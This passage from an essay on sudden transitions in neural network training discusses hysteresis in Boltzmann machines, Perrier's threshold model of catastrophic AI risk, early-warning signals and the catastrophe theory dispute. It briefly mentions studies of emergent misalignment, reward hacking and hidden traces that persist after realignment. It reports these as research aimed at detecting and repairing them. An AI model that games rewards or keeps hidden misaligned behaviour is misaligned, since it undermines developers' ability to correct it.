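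This part of the work supports the view that thresholds can be computed in advance. A simplified theory gives w = 4 for the first split. Fits to measurements gave 4 for pictures of faces, 4.45 for handwritten digits and 5.25 for human genetic data, so the theory was at most about a quarter below the measured value. Bachtis and colleagues expected a somewhat higher value in practice because the theory leaves out the bias terms that real networks have.

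The hysteresis appeared in a separate experiment. They froze the weights of partly trained networks and added an outside field that favored one of the two clouds. They slowly raised the field, reversed it and brought it back to zero. The samples stayed in one cloud after the field had turned against it, then jumped to the other. The magnet model behind the theory shows how the effect grows. Its average state m satisfies

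m = tanh((w²/16)(m + h))

where h is the field. At w = 4 there is no hysteresis. At w = 4.4 the samples switch only once the opposing field exceeds 0.05, and at w = 5 it has to exceed 0.16.

The control parameter in this loop is the field, which does not change during training. Bachtis and colleagues also followed samples through the saved networks from least to most trained and back, and got the same results near the critical point. The same network can therefore have a soft, reversible transition in one parameter and a hard one in another. A developer who found no hysteresis in the first would have no reason to expect it in the second.

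*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) is about the size of the damage. Its model uses no data and describes a system with one state variable and a control parameter α that fluctuates randomly. The loss is zero until α exceeds a critical value, when the system jumps to a distant state and causes a large loss. Perrier concludes that for extreme losses, the probability of exceeding a given size is essentially the probability of crossing the threshold.

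That conclusion requires every crossing to cause an unlimited loss. With finite losses, the probability of exceeding a given loss shrinks toward zero as that loss grows, while the probability of crossing stays fixed, so the two probabilities can't agree for arbitrarily large losses. Perrier does assume a jump that becomes infinite at the threshold, but in the worked example, the potential x³ − αx has a stable state at √(α/3), which grows from zero. If the loss is x², it equals α/3 at that state, so large losses occur only when α is far past the threshold. The example also has no stable state for negative α, where the model is supposed to have a safe one.

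A weaker version holds if every crossing causes at least some fixed loss. The probability of a loss that large is then at least the probability of crossing, so keeping α well away from the threshold is worthwhile. But Perrier doesn't settle what α would be in a real AI system, and suggests computing resources or the strength of attacks, among other candidates.

Unlike bridge engineers, developers can also undo a crossing by reloading weights they saved before it. This works regardless of hysteresis, because it restores the earlier state instead of reversing the cause. Developers lose the training done since then, and someone has to notice the change and know which saved version is clean. The traces that Dubiński and colleagues found after realignment showed only under particular prompts, which suggests that a clean version is hard to identify. Reloading also can't reverse what a deployed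 model has already done. Hysteresis matters most to developers who want to repair a model by further training, and the fine-tuning cycles with only good or only bad data left open whether it affects such repairs.

### Warning signs before a threshold

Even if a threshold can't be calculated, there may be signs that the system is approaching it. As an eigenvalue approaches the stability boundary, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. The Millennium Bridge shows how informative this slower recovery can be. Suppose again that each walker contributes −180 to the damping, and that the bridge has the mass of 113,000 kg used in the simulations by Belykh and colleagues.

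| Walkers | Damping left | Time for a disturbance to shrink by 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 seconds |
| 100 | 38% | 20 seconds |
| 150 | 8% | 100 seconds |
| 160 | 1.5% | 500 seconds |

With 150 people on the deck, pushing it and timing its recovery would have given a clear warning, even though an observer watching only for large swaying would have noticed little. Because damping falls linearly with the number of walkers, measurements at 0 and 100 walkers would have been enough to estimate the critical number. The pessimists' objection to small-scale tests therefore holds when testers only observe behavior, but is much weaker when they measure recovery.

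Random disturbances can also reveal an approaching loss of stability, without a deliberate push. If each step multiplies a deviation by m and adds fresh noise, the variance of the deviations is proportional to 1/(1 − m²), so it rises about tenfold as m goes from 0.9 to 0.99. Successive deviations also become more alike, and many warning methods look for this. Before a flip bifurcation, m approaches −1. The variance rises just as much, but successive deviations increasingly have opposite signs. A method that looked only for growing similarity would therefore miss the flip bifurcation, which is the loss of stability that matters most in gradient descent.

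We can't tell from these signals whether the onset will be soft or hard, because that depends on the Lyapunov coefficient. A hard onset may also come sooner than the signals suggest. In the earlier equation dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵, the push needed to start the oscillation shrinks from 0.34 at μ = −0.1 to 0.10 at μ = −0.01, so ordinary noise can trigger the jump before the eigenvalue reaches zero.

Sudden changes that come from noise, a fast-moving parameter or leaving a saddle point give no such warning, because no state gradually loses stability. The perceptron is an intermediate case. At 1.69, where the perfect solution becomes the more favorable one, the curvature that holds the imperfect state in place is still 93% of its value with no data, and it approaches zero only near 2.08. A large enough chance fluctuation between those two values would produce the jump with almost no slowing beforehand.

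False alarms are also possible, such as the peak in reward variance that Prime Intellect saw while a hidden word was spreading. Slow recovery can be harmless too, because a disturbance along the flat directions of a large network's loss hardly fades at any stage of training. A test therefore has to measure recovery in the behavior of interest, not in the weights as a whole.

The best positive test on training runs comes from Bachtis and colleagues. They saved a Boltzmann machine about a thousand times during training and measured how long samples from each saved copy took to settle. As the theory predicted, both the settling time and the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the samples respond to a small field, rose sharply toward the first split. In larger networks the susceptibility grew by several powers of ten, and the only quantity they adjusted to fit the theory was the critical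 point. The same rise preceded the later splits. They determined which direction to monitor from the network's own weights, so they did not need to know in advance what it would learn.

That result concerns samples from frozen weights in a type of network whose theory physicists understand unusually well. Essex and colleagues found comparable evidence in their Hopfield network, where the eigenvalue of a stable state rose toward zero just before the state vanished. There is much less evidence from language models. Rao and colleagues found no clear spike in the size of the gradient when misalignment emerged, but the gradient does not measure recovery from a disturbance. Studies of reward hacking have mostly tracked how often models hack, rather than disturbing the models and measuring their recovery.

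The push test proposed for fine-tuning would take fairly little compute at any stage of training. Researchers could copy the model, nudge one copy slightly toward the unwanted behavior, train both on identical batches and measure how quickly the difference fades.

### The dispute over catastrophe theory

Perrier's model draws on catastrophe theory, which had been proposed half a century earlier as an explanation for sudden change in many fields. The mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to classify how the resting states of a system appear and vanish as a few parameters vary. It applies to systems that settle at the minimum of a potential. With two parameters, the typical form is the cusp. One parameter creates a region with two stable states, and the other switches the system between them. The Boltzmann machine fits this description, with w as the first parameter and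 the field as the second.

Christopher Zeeman, another mathematician, applied the cusp far beyond physics. In one model, a dog feeling both rage and fear suddenly attacks or flees. In another, which Zeeman built with several colleagues, rising tension and alienation lead to a riot at Gartree, an English prison.

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such applications in *Nature* in 1977. They objected that nobody had shown that dogs or prisons minimize a potential, and that the models' variables were too vague to measure properly. They also argued that the mathematics could not support the conclusions. Thom's theorem describes a system only near one point, and only up to a smooth stretching of the axes. It can't justify a particular curve across the whole range of behavior, so the modelers had in effect chosen those curves themselves.

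Supporters replied in the same journal that the critics had chosen weak examples and misunderstood parts of the theory. They pointed to successes in physics, such as explaining the buckling of structures and the bright lines that form where curved surfaces focus light. These successes were real, but they don't resolve the objection to the prison model, where the cusp stood in for equations that nobody had. Researchers in optics and engineering already had the governing equations and used catastrophe theory to analyze them.

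Part of the old criticism has less force for AI, because in gradient descent on a fixed loss, the loss is a potential, and researchers can measure every weight. The objection still applies to two networks trained against each other, which have no shared potential. It also applies to Perrier, who assumes a potential without identifying the state or the parameter. It applies less to Johnson and Huo, who start from the actual equations of attention, but they rely on resemblance to extend their results from a simplified attention head to commercial chatbots.

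A cusp would also be easy to fit to much of the data on sudden shifts in AI, so a good fit would be weak evidence of a bifurcation. For example, a cusp could match a few points on the steep curve of reward hacking under a KL penalty, even though no state loses stability there. A better test is to derive the threshold from the mechanism before training on both sides of it, as Rad and colleagues did with their error-prone checker.
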